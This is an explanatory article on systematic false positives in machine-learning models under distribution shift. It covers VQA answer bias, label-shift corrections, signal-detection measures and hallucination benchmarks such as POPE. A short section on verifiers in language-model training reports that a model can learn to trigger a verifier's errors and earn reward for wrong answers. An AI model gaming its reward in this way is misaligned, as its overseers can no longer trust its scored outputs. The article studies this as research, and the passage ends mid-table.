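# Systematic false positives under distribution shift in proxy-optimised models

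## What systematic false positives are and where they come from

A false positive is a report that something is present or correct when it is not. It is systematic when it depends on features of the input, so that it recurs on similar inputs and does not average out over many cases. Visual question answering provides an early, well-measured example. A program receives a photograph and a written question, such as "Is there a clock in the picture?", and answers with a word or short phrase. In the mid-2010s, many of these programs learned from the VQA dataset, a large collection of questions and human answers.

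### A dataset in which the answer was usually yes

The VQA dataset holds about 614,000 questions on 204,000 photographs, and people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs. Someone looking at a street without a clock tower rarely thinks to ask whether it has one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions that began "Is there a clock". On questions that began "Do you see a", a program could score 87% by answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question or using the picture. Among open questions, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of those that began "What sport is". *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) had already reported that a neural network could get more than 78% of the dataset's yes/no questions right from the words alone, though the paper's own study concerned clip-art scenes.

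Data like these contain very few examples of absence. Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, tested what happens when absence becomes common. They asked the system that won the 2016 VQA Challenge whether named objects were present in photographs. The system had learned from the VQA photographs and a second collection called Visual Genome. The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest. The system got 86.3% of the "yes" questions right and 11.2% of the "no" questions.

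Some of those errors may come from difficulty. Kafle and Kanan deliberately favoured absent objects that resembled something in the picture, asking about a truck in a street scene, say, and not about a couch. But difficulty can't be the main cause, because the same design got 92.3% of the "no" questions right after they retrained it on evenly balanced questions. (The systems date from 2016, and their error rates do not carry over to modern vision-language models.)

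### Animals in bare rock

This kind of error can also have causes other than lopsided answers. Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tried Visual Chatbot, an online demonstration that answered questions about any picture a visitor supplied. It reported animals in pictures of plain rocks, and it captioned a picture of a stick lying on dirt "a bird is standing on a rock in the snow".

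Visual Chatbot learned from different data, so the 87% figure does not explain its behaviour. For *Visual Dialog*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016), who built the demonstration, paired workers so that one asked questions about a photograph after seeing only a one-line caption. These workers therefore asked about many things that weren't in the photograph. "Yes" made up 46.96% of the yes/no replies, against 61.40% in the VQA dataset, so the training answers leaned slightly towards "no".

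Shane's explanation is that nearly every training picture contained a bird, a person or some other animal, and that the program may never have been trained on a picture of just rocks. That fits the source of the photographs, COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. The program's design may also have contributed. The dialogue model takes a caption as the opening of the conversation, and the code for a later version of the demonstration, Cloud-CV's *visual chatbot*, loads a separate captioning model to write one. If the caption mentions a bird that isn't there, the answers that follow build on that error. Shane's stick example seems to be a case of this. Her examples are anecdotes, though, with no count of how often the program got an empty scene right, and nobody has tested the two explanations separately on her pictures.

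### Rates, errors and shifts

The challenge winner's results, rounded to 100 questions of each kind, are enough to define the usual measures. For simplicity, the table counts every wrong answer to a "no" question as a "yes", although the system could in principle return any word.

| | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| System answers "yes" | 86 | 89 |
| System answers otherwise | 14 | 11 |

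The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the model calls positive, here 86%. The false-negative rate is the share of actual positives that the model misses, or one minus the TPR, here 14%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the model calls positive, here 89%. Precision is the share of positive calls that are right, here 86 out of 175, or 49%. The base rate is the share of cases in a population that are actually positive, and Kafle and Kanan set it at 50%. On their questions, a "yes" from the winning system carried no useful information, because the system gave that answer slightly more often when the object was missing.

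The denominator of the FPR is the number of actually negative cases, so a test without such cases cannot measure it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of programs that check other models' answers, reports a rate as not applicable when its denominator is zero. The clock questions in the VQA dataset had almost no negative cases, so a program that answered "yes" to all of them would have an accuracy of 98% despite an FPR of 100%.

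In a model with many classes, a false positive for class *k* is a prediction of *k* when the true class is another. In Penumbric's interview *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, Shane describes a running joke in the field that image-recognition programs tended to answer "giraffe" for pictures that matched nothing well. Each such answer is a false positive for giraffes and a false negative for whatever the picture showed.

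*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic checkers, distinguishes random from systematic errors. An error is random if, once the true verdict is fixed, it does not depend on the question or the answer. A checker that reverses one verdict in five at random makes random errors, while one that accepts any answer containing a particular word makes systematic errors. Asymmetry is a separate property, which means that errors fall on one side, or on one wrong answer, more often than expected from chance or the training data. For example, a checker that reverses some rejections at random but never reverses an acceptance makes random errors that all fall on one side.

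Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* divides it by what stays fixed:

- In label shift, base rates change while the cases within each class look the same as before. A disease becomes more common and its symptoms stay as they were.
- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not. A model learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons of them.
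- In concept shift, the right answer itself changes. The usual name for a soft drink depends on the part of the United States in which one asks.

Real shifts often change both the base rate and what negative cases look like. In the VQA dataset, by Kafle and Kanan's count, 79% of questions that began "Is there a" had the answer "yes". Their own test lowered that share to 50% and also made the absent objects more confusable. The base rate alone can change precision a lot. If the winning system kept the two rates in the table but was tested on a population with 79% positives, its precision would be about 78% instead of 49%.

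### Two ways a proxy enters

A proxy objective is a measurable score that developers use to train or select a model, in place of what its users want. Das and colleagues hoped that programs like theirs would help visually impaired people understand their surroundings. As a proxy, they measured how highly a program ranked the human reply among 100 candidate answers.

In this first sense of proxy, accuracy on the training data stands in for usefulness elsewhere. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) tested three systems on 263 questions, each paired with at least 25 pictures, to see how often the answer changed with the picture. The simplest system gave the same answer for at least half the pictures on 56% of the questions, and the 2016 challenge winner did so on 40%. Where the winner gave the same answer for just over half the pictures,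 its accuracy was 73%, compared with 60% overall. The researchers call such behaviour in some sense "correct", because the training objective rewards a model for capturing the statistics of its dataset. On that account, the optimisation worked, and the problem is the difference between the dataset and the setting where the model is used.

Another result from Kafle and Kanan supports this. They trained one copy of a model on their full dataset and another only on questions with rare answers, then tested both on questions with rare answers. The second copy did better on every type of question. It had an advantage because it had no common answers to fall back on, but the comparison still shows that the model design could learn rare answers and that common answers had interfered with learning them.

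An ordinary test set hides this because it comes from the same source as the training data and has the same bias. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes a model's error rate on its test set from its "operational error" in open-world use.

In the second sense of proxy, a model's output becomes the target of another optimiser after training, and that optimiser can be a crowd of people. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice and soon all wear Oxfords, without being any more creditworthy. The model may have been accurate when the lender adopted it, but its approvals become false positives because applicants now choose their shoes to get approved.

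In current language-model training, the second optimiser is often another training run. A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects another model's answers, for instance by comparing the last line of a solution with an answer key. It returns a reward, commonly 1 or 0, and training adjusts the other model to raise that reward. Egashira and colleagues write the verifier as a function *V* of a question *x* and an answer *y*, with reward *r* = *V*(*x*, *y*), and contrast it with a hypothetical perfect verifier *V\**. A false positive is an answer for which *V* returns 1 but *V\** would return 0.

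Researchers disagree about how often a proxy differs from what it is meant to measure. Gandhudi (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, holds that verifiers are exact in mathematics and code but are proxies elsewhere, where training passes their errors on to the model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, argue that verifiers make errors even in mathematics and code, and the evidence they collect favours their view. For example, a string-matching checker can reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and unit tests pass incorrect programs.

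Here the optimisation itself produces the distribution shift. Each round of training makes the kinds of answer that the verifier accepts more common, including wrong ones, so the verifier faces a different mix of answers from the one it was tested on. Egashira and colleagues point out that random errors keep a constant rate throughout training, while the rate of systematic errors can change, because the model can learn to trigger or avoid them. Both senses of proxy can also apply at once, when a judge model that learned to be accurate on ordinary answers supplies the reward for a model whose answers are no longer ordinary.

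### Why the direction needs explaining

These causes can also produce false negatives. In the same VQA dataset, Goyal and colleagues found that the answer to questions beginning "Is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time. A model that learns this pattern will tend to answer "no" even when the man is standing.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) tests the general point by rearranging the VQA data so that, for each type of question, the answers in the test portion differ from those in the training portion, without changing the kinds of picture. The yes/no accuracy of one widely used system fell from 78.5% to 35.3%. This is lower than a coin toss would score because no pairing of question type and answer appears in both portions. Always giving the most common training answer scored 14.7%, and a network that received only the question scored 35.7%,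 no worse than the system that also had the picture. The common answer need not be "yes". In one of the paper's examples, training questions that began "Is the person" mostly had the answer "no", and models that rely on this do badly where the right answer is "yes".

Misleading cues can also cause both false positives and false negatives. *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (Shane, Nautilus, 2018) describes how Microsoft's image-labelling service tagged sheep in green, treeless landscapes that contained none. Image-recognition programs also missed real sheep in unusual contexts, labelling sheep indoors as cats, sheep on leashes as dogs, and sheep painted orange as flowers. The same association between sheep and grassland accounts for both kinds of mistake, and which kind a user sees depends on the pictures.

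The direction of the errors sometimes depends on how the data was collected. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and physical activity. In use, it would probably produce false positives, because a healthy man of seventy resembles the patients more than he resembles the students. If the start-up had compared young patients with healthy pensioners, the classifier would have missed the disease in older men for the same reason.

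Whether an error is a false positive depends on which answer counts as positive. Kafle and Kanan included absurd questions, about objects missing from the picture, for which the right answer was "Does not apply". A classifier that received only the words got 96.7% of these right, but only 6.8% when the same questions were genuine. The many genuine questions it wrongly answered with "Does not apply" are false positives if that answer counts as an alarm, but missed cases if the aim is to detect the objects.

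Verifiers also differ in the direction of their errors. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. Training against a verifier then shifts the balance towards false positives, because it reinforces wrong answers that earn the reward, whereas a model that loses reward for a correct answer in one format can often switch to another format and stay correct.

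## How asymmetric errors are measured

A model's mix of errors depends on its TPR, its FPR and the base rate in the population where people use it. Suppose a hospital runs a classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 on 10,000 cases. The table compares a population in which half the cases are positive with one in which 1% are.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 5,000 | 100 |
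| Actual negatives | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| True positives | 4,500 | 90 |
| Misses | 500 | 10 |
| False positives | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |

In the balanced population, the classifier makes twice as many misses as false positives. Where positives are rare, it makes almost fifty false positives for every miss, and about five in six of its alarms are false. The false-positive rate and the miss rate are the same in both populations, but the mix of errors reverses because the second has far more negatives to misclassify and far fewer positives to miss. Most of a model's errors can therefore be false positives because of the population it is tested on, so a tester who wants to know whether the model itself is more prone to false positives than to misses has to measure the two rates separately.

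### Figures that change with the base rate

Accuracy rises between the two columns, but the share of alarms that are correct falls sharply. A program that always answered "no" would be 99% accurate in the second population. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that accuracy gives false alarms and missed cases equal weight, describes performance at a single threshold, and assumes that the population in use resembles the test population. They conclude that comparing accuracy across samples with different base rates generally makes no sense.

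Precision depends on the base rate too, in a way that one can calculate. With π for the base rate, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give the formula

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

A tester can measure the two rates on any convenient mix of cases and then calculate precision for each population of interest. Each population's base rate must come from a labelled sample or from a method that estimates it without labels. The formula also assumes label shift, so if the negatives become harder, the old FPR no longer applies.

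Brabec and colleagues show that a change of base rate can reverse the ranking of two classifiers by F1, a common summary score that is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. One classifier in their paper has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.001. At a 50% base rate its F1 is 0.75, well below the 0.92 of the classifier in the table. At a 1% base rate its F1 is 0.71, while the other classifier's falls to 0.26. Two published F1 scores from test sets with different base rates are therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

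A simple test for over-prediction is to divide the number of positive calls by the number of actual positives. In the example, this predicted-to-observed ratio is 4,750 / 5,000, or 0.95, in the balanced population and 585 / 100, or 5.85, in the other. The ratio needs only two totals, so it suits deployed systems whose users learn how many positives there were but not which cases they were.

False positives and misses cancel out in the ratio. At a base rate of one third, the same classifier makes 333 of each, and the ratio is exactly 1. A high ratio also does not show that the model has changed, since the original TPR and FPR produce a ratio of 5.85 at a 1% base rate. The observed ratio should instead be compared with the one that the known rates predict, which is TPR + FPR × (1 − π) / π. If the hospital found a ratio of 12 at a 1% base rate, and the TPR had not changed, the FPR would have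 risen to about 0.11.

### Discrimination and readiness to say yes

A model can produce more false positives because it tells the two classes apart less well, or because it answers "yes" more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, has a separate measure for each. It assumes that every case yields some amount of evidence and the observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for negatives and another, centred higher, for positives. In the simplest version, both curves have the same spread.

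The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the centres of the curves, in units of their spread. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A positive *c* means reluctance to answer "yes", and a negative *c* means readiness. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to compute such measures. For yes/no answers the formulas are

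*d′* = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

*c* = −(z(TPR) + z(FPR)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64.

The classifier in the table has a *d′* of 2.93 and a *c* of 0.18 at either base rate, so it discriminates well and leans slightly towards "no". Suppose the hospital then uses it on a new group of patients, and the TPR stays at 0.90 while the FPR rises to 0.30. *d′* falls to 1.81 and *c* moves to −0.38. The fall in *d′* means the evidence separates positives from negatives less well. The change in *c* means the threshold is now below the midpoint, so the classifier is more likely to raise a false alarm on a negative than to miss a positive.

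The threshold may have stayed the same even though *c* fell, because *c* is measured from the midpoint between the two curves. If the new negatives look more like positives, so that their curve moves 1.12 units up the scale, the gap between the curves shrinks by 1.12 and the midpoint rises by 0.56. With the threshold fixed, *c* then falls by 0.56, which matches the change in the example. If the hospital had instead lowered the threshold and neither curve had moved, an FPR of 0.30 would have come with a TPR of 0.99, a *c* of −0.94 and the old *d′* of 2.93.

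*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) uses a rule of thumb to distinguish response bias from lost sensitivity in language models that apply a user's preferences where they should not. Under this rule, hits and false alarms that rise together suggest a response bias, while more false alarms with fewer hits suggest lost sensitivity. In the paper's experiments, hits and false alarms generally rose together.

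Even a change in *c* with a constant *d′* does not prove that the decision rule changed, as Witt, Taylor and colleagues argue in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. If a new camera made every picture look slightly more like a positive, both curves would shift up together, and the answers would be the same as if someone had lowered the threshold.

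In language models, the criterion (*c*) often shifts without a reliable change in *d′*. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports 14 comparisons in which the researchers tried to bias a model's answers. *c* moved reliably in all 14, but *d′* did so in only three. Changing the order of the answer options alone moved *c* by 0.78 on average, so a measured *c* applies to the combination of model and prompt.

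Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, found large differences in *c* among 19 models tested in June and July 2026. The models judged whether each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or AI-generated, with "AI" as the positive answer. Claude Fable 5 detected all 132 generated images but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI, which gave it a *d′* of 3.41 and a *c* of −0.97. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower *d′*, 3.13, and a weaker bias, toward answering "real", with a *c* of 0.44. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was higher, at 92.8% compared with 88.6% for Claude Fable 5.

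Adults in their twenties and thirties had a *d′* of about 2.4 and a *c* near zero. The models' *c* ranged from −1.10 to 1.45, so the same task produced extreme over-reporting in some models and extreme under-reporting in others. Llama 4 Maverick, at the under-reporting end, detected only 9.1% of the portraits ChatGPT had made.

A perfect detection rate has no finite z-score, so Kim and colleagues applied the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each count. Claude Fable 5's 132 hits out of 132 become 132.5 out of 133. So when the detection rate is near perfect, *d′* depends partly on the correction and the number of test cases.

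Comparing *c* between benchmarks needs more care. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) analysed When2Call, which tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it was needed, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The criterion distinguishes the two models, but Dong and colleagues warn that its value depends on each benchmark's mix of examples.

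A model's errors on yes/no questions can reflect a bias towards one answer word as well as a reluctance to recommend acting. To separate the two, one study asked questions such as whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room. Most models answered "yes" too rarely. The study then reversed the wording, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant "act". In four of the 16 models, the apparent reluctance was mostly a bias towards the word "no". The other twelve were reluctant to recommend acting under either wording.

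The assumption of equal spreads is another weak point. If it holds, a plot of z(TPR) against z(FPR) across thresholds is a straight line with a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions over 168,000 trials and found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. With such slopes, a change of threshold can appear as a loss of sensitivity when *d′* is calculated with the simple formula. If the classifier in the table had a slope of 0.6, lowering its threshold until the FPR reached 0.30 would cut its calculated *d′* from 2.93 to 2.48, even though its evidence would be as good as before.

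### The area under the ROC curve

The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold varies. The area under it (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Hansen et al., 2024) shows that AUROC also equals one minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. Unlike accuracy, which depends on the base rate, AUROC stays the same under label shift.

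The AUROC does not depend on the threshold that people use. In the two-curve model, a *d′* of 2.93 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98, which stays the same even if the threshold is lowered until 30% of negatives raise an alarm. Flores and colleagues add that the AUROC describes a perfectly calibrated version of the model, one whose stated probabilities match real frequencies. It can therefore overstate how reliable the model's actual outputs are, especially after a shift.

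Many researchers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve instead when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues dispute that it is generally better. The measure gives more weight to false positives among the highest scores, which suits a search for a few good drug candidates but not a screening programme that must avoid missing cases. It also changes with the base rate, so its values, like F1 scores, can't be compared directly across populations.

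### Counting the yes answers

Benchmarks for vision-language models often use a simpler measure, the share of questions a model answers "yes". If exactly half the questions have the answer "yes", a model that answers "yes" much more than half the time is over-reporting. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, a widely used test of this kind in which models answer whether named objects appear in COCO photographs. It has six questions about each of 500 photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. On its hardest version, three models of the time answered "yes" to more than 98% of the questions, and none of the three got more than 51% right.

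When "yes" is the correct answer to half the questions, the share of "yes" answers is the average of the TPR and the FPR. A share of 50% therefore shows only that false positives and misses are equally common, which would also be expected if each answer were chosen by a coin toss.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 1,129 questions about illusions, charts and edited pictures, uses two measures. The Yes Percentage Difference is the share of questions that a model answers with "yes" minus the share for which "yes" is correct. The False Positive Ratio is the share of wrong answers that are "yes", ideally 0.5. *EmotionHallucer* (2025) also reports both measures, and *IllusionBench+* (2025) uses the ratio, which it writes as FP / (FP + FN).

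The False Positive Ratio divides false positives by all errors, whereas the FPR divides them by all negatives. In the worked example, the False Positive Ratio is 33% at a 50% base rate and 98% at a 1% base rate, while the FPR is 5% at both. The Yes Percentage Difference goes from −2.5 to +4.85 percentage points. The second figure looks modest, even though the model predicts 5.85 times as many positives as there are. Both measures are informative when questions are balanced between positives and negatives, and misleading otherwise.

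Paired questions give a stricter check. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, used six benchmarks in which two prompts differ slightly and only one has the answer "yes". A model that always answers "yes" gets half the prompts right but none of the pairs. On three of the benchmarks, including HallusionBench, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" more than 90% of the time, although "yes" was correct for about half the prompts.

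The count also depends on how the evaluation code reads the answer, and a faulty method can create an apparent yes-bias. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5 on the hardest version of POPE and read the same outputs in two ways. The first method, which was faulty, compared the scores of two vocabulary entries, for "yes" and "no", that the model never produces at that point in a reply. The second included the entries the model does produce. The share of "yes" answers was 76.0% with the first method and 45.2% with the second. By the paper's counts, the FPR was 56% with the first and 12% with the second.

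### When errors fall on one wrong answer

When a question has more than two possible answers, asymmetric errors can cluster on one wrong answer. To measure this, researchers pick the wrong answer they expect, usually the most common answer in the training data, and calculate its share of all errors. That share means little without a comparison to chance. If a question has ten possible answers and the errors are spread evenly, each of the nine wrong answers gets about 11% of the errors.

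The POPE paper made this kind of comparison with captions. Among the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, it counted those that models mentioned but that were not in the photograph. On average, about half of these belonged to the ten most frequent kinds, compared with the 12.5% expected if they were spread evenly over all 80. A fair baseline would be somewhat lower than 12.5%, because frequent objects are more often present and so have fewer chances to be false positives.

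An even spread of errors is often the wrong baseline for counting questions. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a dog edited to have five legs, and it miscounts by one in either direction equally often. Half its errors would be "four" even if it had no bias towards ordinary dogs. Experiments with altered pictures have to allow for such near misses, for example by checking how often the model gives the same wrong number for unfamiliar objects.

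### Too few negatives, wrong labels and easy cases

Low FPRs are hard to measure because the tester sees few or no false positives. Suppose a model makes no false positives on 300 negatives. If its true FPR were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only FPRs above roughly 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of negatives approximates this limit. At a 1% base rate and a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 1% gives a precision of about 48%, so a model with no false positives in the test could still be wrong in about half of its alarms in use. A precision of 90% would require an FPR of about 0.1%, and supporting that figure takes roughly 3,000 negatives with no false positives.

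The portrait study's main set has 66 real photographs. A model that raises no false alarms on them could still have a false positive rate above 4%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber true ones if one portrait in a hundred were generated.

Brabec and colleagues prove that if the TPR and FPR are both known to within 10% of their own values, the calculated precision is off by at most 10 percentage points at any base rate. A small FPR is hard to estimate that accurately, since an estimate based on ten false positives has a standard error of about 30% of its value. They also advise against discarding positives to make the test set match the real base rate. A set of 10,000 cases with only 100 positives gives a poor estimate of the TPR, and the formula for precision makes the matching unnecessary.

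Wrong reference labels can distort the FPR in either direction. If a model has a true FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 0.90, and 1% of the examples labelled negative are actually positive, the measured FPR is about 1%, ten times the true rate. This happens because the model correctly flags most of the mislabelled positives, which are then counted as false positives.

Mislabelled positives, by contrast, hide false positives. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel POPE's photographs. Of the official "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, while only 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. POPE had therefore often scored a model's report of an absent object as correct. On the version of POPE with randomly chosen absent objects, the corrected labels almost doubled the false-positive count for most models.

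The corrections also changed the rankings. Under the old labels, InternVL2.5-26B and Ovis2-8B had almost the same F1 averaged over POPE's three versions, 90.1% and 90.0%, but InternVL averaged 217 false positives and 98 misses, while Ovis averaged 76 and 210. With corrected labels, Ovis scored 94.1% and InternVL 91.3%, because the faulty "yes" labels had favoured the model that answered yes more often.

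The choice of negatives can matter more than the labels. POPE's three versions use the same photographs and the same questions about present objects, and differ only in the absent objects they ask about. One version draws these at random, another uses objects that are common in COCO, and the hardest uses objects that usually appear alongside what is in the picture. In Neuhaus and Hein's results under the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO found 1,439 of 1,500 present objects in each version. It also reported 107 of 1,500 absent objects in the random version, 319 in the common-object version and 506 in the hardest, so its FPR rose from 7% to 34%. By the formulas above, its *d′* fell from 3.21 to 2.16 and its *c* moved from −0.14 to −0.66, although the model and the form of the question stayed the same.

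## How class frequencies and misleading cues tilt errors, in theory

One model's false positive rate rose almost fivefold between POPE's easiest and hardest versions, although the base rate stayed at 50%. Bayes' rule shows why a change in the base rate cannot cause such a rise, and a short calculation with two features shows what kind of change can.

### The label-shift formula

The calculation is simplest in odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.90 means odds of 9. For a case with features *x*, Bayes' rule gives

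odds that the case is positive = base-rate odds × P(*x* | positive) / P(*x* | negative).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such features are among positives than among negatives. Under label shift, the cases within each class look the same as before, so the likelihood ratio stays the same. Writing the equation once for each population and dividing one by the other gives

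new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

Suppose a model trained on data that was half positive gives a case a score of 0.90. That score corresponds to odds of 9, and the training base rate corresponds to odds of 1. In a population with 1% positives, the base-rate odds are 1/99, so the odds for this case fall to 9/99, or 0.091, which is a probability of 0.083. The model still returns 0.90 because its input hasn't changed. A user who reads the score as a probability would expect nine in ten such cases to be positive, but only one in twelve would be.

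Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent formula for two classes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker give the version for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. This version multiplies each class's score by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the scores to add up to one. Their motivating example is the case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people and so train a model at a base rate not found in any real clinic.

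The correction adds the same constant, here −4.60, to the log-odds of every score. Flores and colleagues point out that an error in a score therefore stays the same size in log-odds but can grow or shrink as a probability. If the right score in the old population was 0.90 and the model returned 0.95, the corrected scores are 0.083 and 0.161, so an overestimate of about 6% becomes one of more than 90%.

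### What label shift changes and what it leaves alone

Label shift doesn't change the TPR or the FPR at a fixed threshold. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove this within demographic groups. A model's score depends only on the features. Under label shift, the features within each class keep the same distribution, so the scores do too, and the same share of each class lies above the threshold.

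Precision fails, as the hospital example showed, and so does the choice of threshold. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy, so in effect they classify a case as positive when its score exceeds 0.5. At a 1% base rate, a case needs an old score of 0.99 to have even a 50% chance of being positive. Cases with scores between 0.5 and 0.99 are therefore more likely to be negative, but the model still reports them all as positive.

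Whether that is a mistake depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2018) proves that changing the base rate has the same effect on the best decision rule as changing the relative weight of false positives and misses. By its formula, the old threshold is still the best one at a 1% base rate if a miss is considered 99 times as bad as a false positive. Some screening programmes may come close to that. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

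If positives become more common, leaving the threshold unadjusted causes avoidable misses. For example, a model trained at a 1% base rate gives a score of 0.083 to a case that has a 90% chance of being positive in a balanced population. A threshold of 0.5 rejects that case.

The loss of accuracy can be modest. Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on artificial data, half from each class, and tested them at nine base rates. Applying the formula with the true base rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% at a base rate of 10%, and from 88.5% to 92.0% at a base rate of 90%. Between 40% and 60%, it added at most 0.2 points.

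Class frequencies in the training data can nevertheless give a model a high FPR from the start. With the two bell curves of signal detection theory and a *d′* of 2, the most accurate threshold on balanced data gives a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16%. If 98% of the training cases are positive, as with the clock questions in the VQA dataset, the odds favour "yes" by 49 to 1 before the model uses the picture. "No" is then the better answer only when the evidence for absence outweighs those odds, so the most accurate threshold is much lower and gives a TPR of 99.8% and an FPR of 83%.

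The model's accuracy is 98.2% on a test set from the same source but drops to 58.5% on balanced questions, even though its TPR and FPR stay the same. The FPR was already high, and the shift only made it visible in the accuracy. The example also shows why a model gives the common answer when an input carries little evidence either way.

### A test on real data

Users of a detector can rarely check such calculations, because they don't know which of its reports are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case where the reports can be checked. Their detector treats a sudden move in the price of S&P 500 futures as a sign that an economic announcement has just come out, and an official calendar shows whether there was one. They ran the same detector on three sets of candidate dates.

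| Candidate dates | Dates with an announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs figures) | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Bayes' rule predicts a precision of 17.7% on the inflation dates, close to what Huang and colleagues measured, whereas averaging the precision on the first two sets would give 95.5%. By their counts, the detector's FPR was about 35% on the inflation dates and 31% on the Fridays, though the Friday figure rests on only 36 dates without an announcement. The detector was therefore poor at rejecting such dates all along, but the Federal Reserve calendar could not show this because it contained none.

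The TPR was less stable. The detector found 90% of the Federal Reserve announcements but only about two thirds of the others, and Huang and colleagues had to use each set's own TPR to make their prediction. The positives in the three sets are different kinds of event, so this was not pure label shift. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) cautions that, in general, the two rates carry over only if the mix of cases within each class, such as patients' ages or stages of disease, stays similar.

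*Dive into Deep Learning* suggests assuming label shift where the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) offers a partial check of this assumption. If the area under the ROC curve differs between the two populations, something besides the base rate has shifted, but an equal area does not prove that only the base rate has shifted.

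### How a misleading cue raises the false-positive rate

At a fixed threshold, the FPR itself can rise only if the negatives change. Suppose a model must decide whether a photograph contains a certain animal, and half the training photographs do. It can use two yes/no features. One is a background cue, such as grass, which is present in 95% of positives and 5% of negatives. The other is a real feature of the animal, which the model detects imperfectly, in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. The two features are independent within each class.

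Each feature adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds. The cue adds ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, when present and subtracts 2.94 when absent. The real feature adds ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, when present and subtracts 1.39 when absent. The base-rate odds are 1, so their logarithm adds nothing. The table gives the resulting probability for each combination of features and how often that combination occurs in the training data.

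| Photograph has | Probability of the animal | Share of positives | Share of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue and feature | 0.987 | 76% | 1% |
| Cue only | 0.826 | 19% | 4% |
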